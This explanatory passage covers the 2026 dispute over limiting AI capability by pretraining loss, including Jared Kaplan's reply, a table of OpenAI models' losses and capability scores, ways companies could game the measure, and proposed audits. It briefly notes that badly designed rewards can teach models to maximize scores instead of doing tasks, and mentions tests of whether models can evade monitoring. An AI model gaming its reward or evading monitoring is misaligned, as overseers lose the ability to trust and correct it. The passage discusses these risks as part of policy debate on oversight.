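Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

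### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly because it describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well and can make it much more capable without changing the loss.

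In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures, which show how much the measure can miss. The capability score combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was much more capable. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning (see also Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

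Pachocki had listed this weakness too, and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan also argues that a company barred from improving its pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. The limit could therefore push developers towards the training method that more easily produces misaligned models.

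Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. The loss is an average per token, and each company decides how to divide text into tokens. Suppose one company divides a passage into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 200. A rival that divides the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and predicts it equally well, reports a loss of 1.00. The rival would seem to be far from a limit that the first company is about to reach. Calculating the loss per character would fix this. It is harder to stop a company from leaving material that resembles the test out of pretraining, reporting a high loss, and teaching the model the same material afterwards. Thezvi raises similar doubts about comparing different companies' figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

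A 2023 US executive order used training compute as a proxy for capability, setting reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, and many used far less. If the order were still in force, its threshold would miss most of these models, because developers have learned to get more capability out of each operation.

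Kaplan would combine benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. Companies would also wait before using a new model to build its successor, and let in outside auditors. A combination of measures is harder to game than a single number, but people must again use judgment when the measures disagree.

The auditors matter most for promises that outsiders can't check. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones, and that it has delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. It also objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait.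 An auditor with access to the training records could check the dates, but what counts as safety research would still be a matter of opinion.
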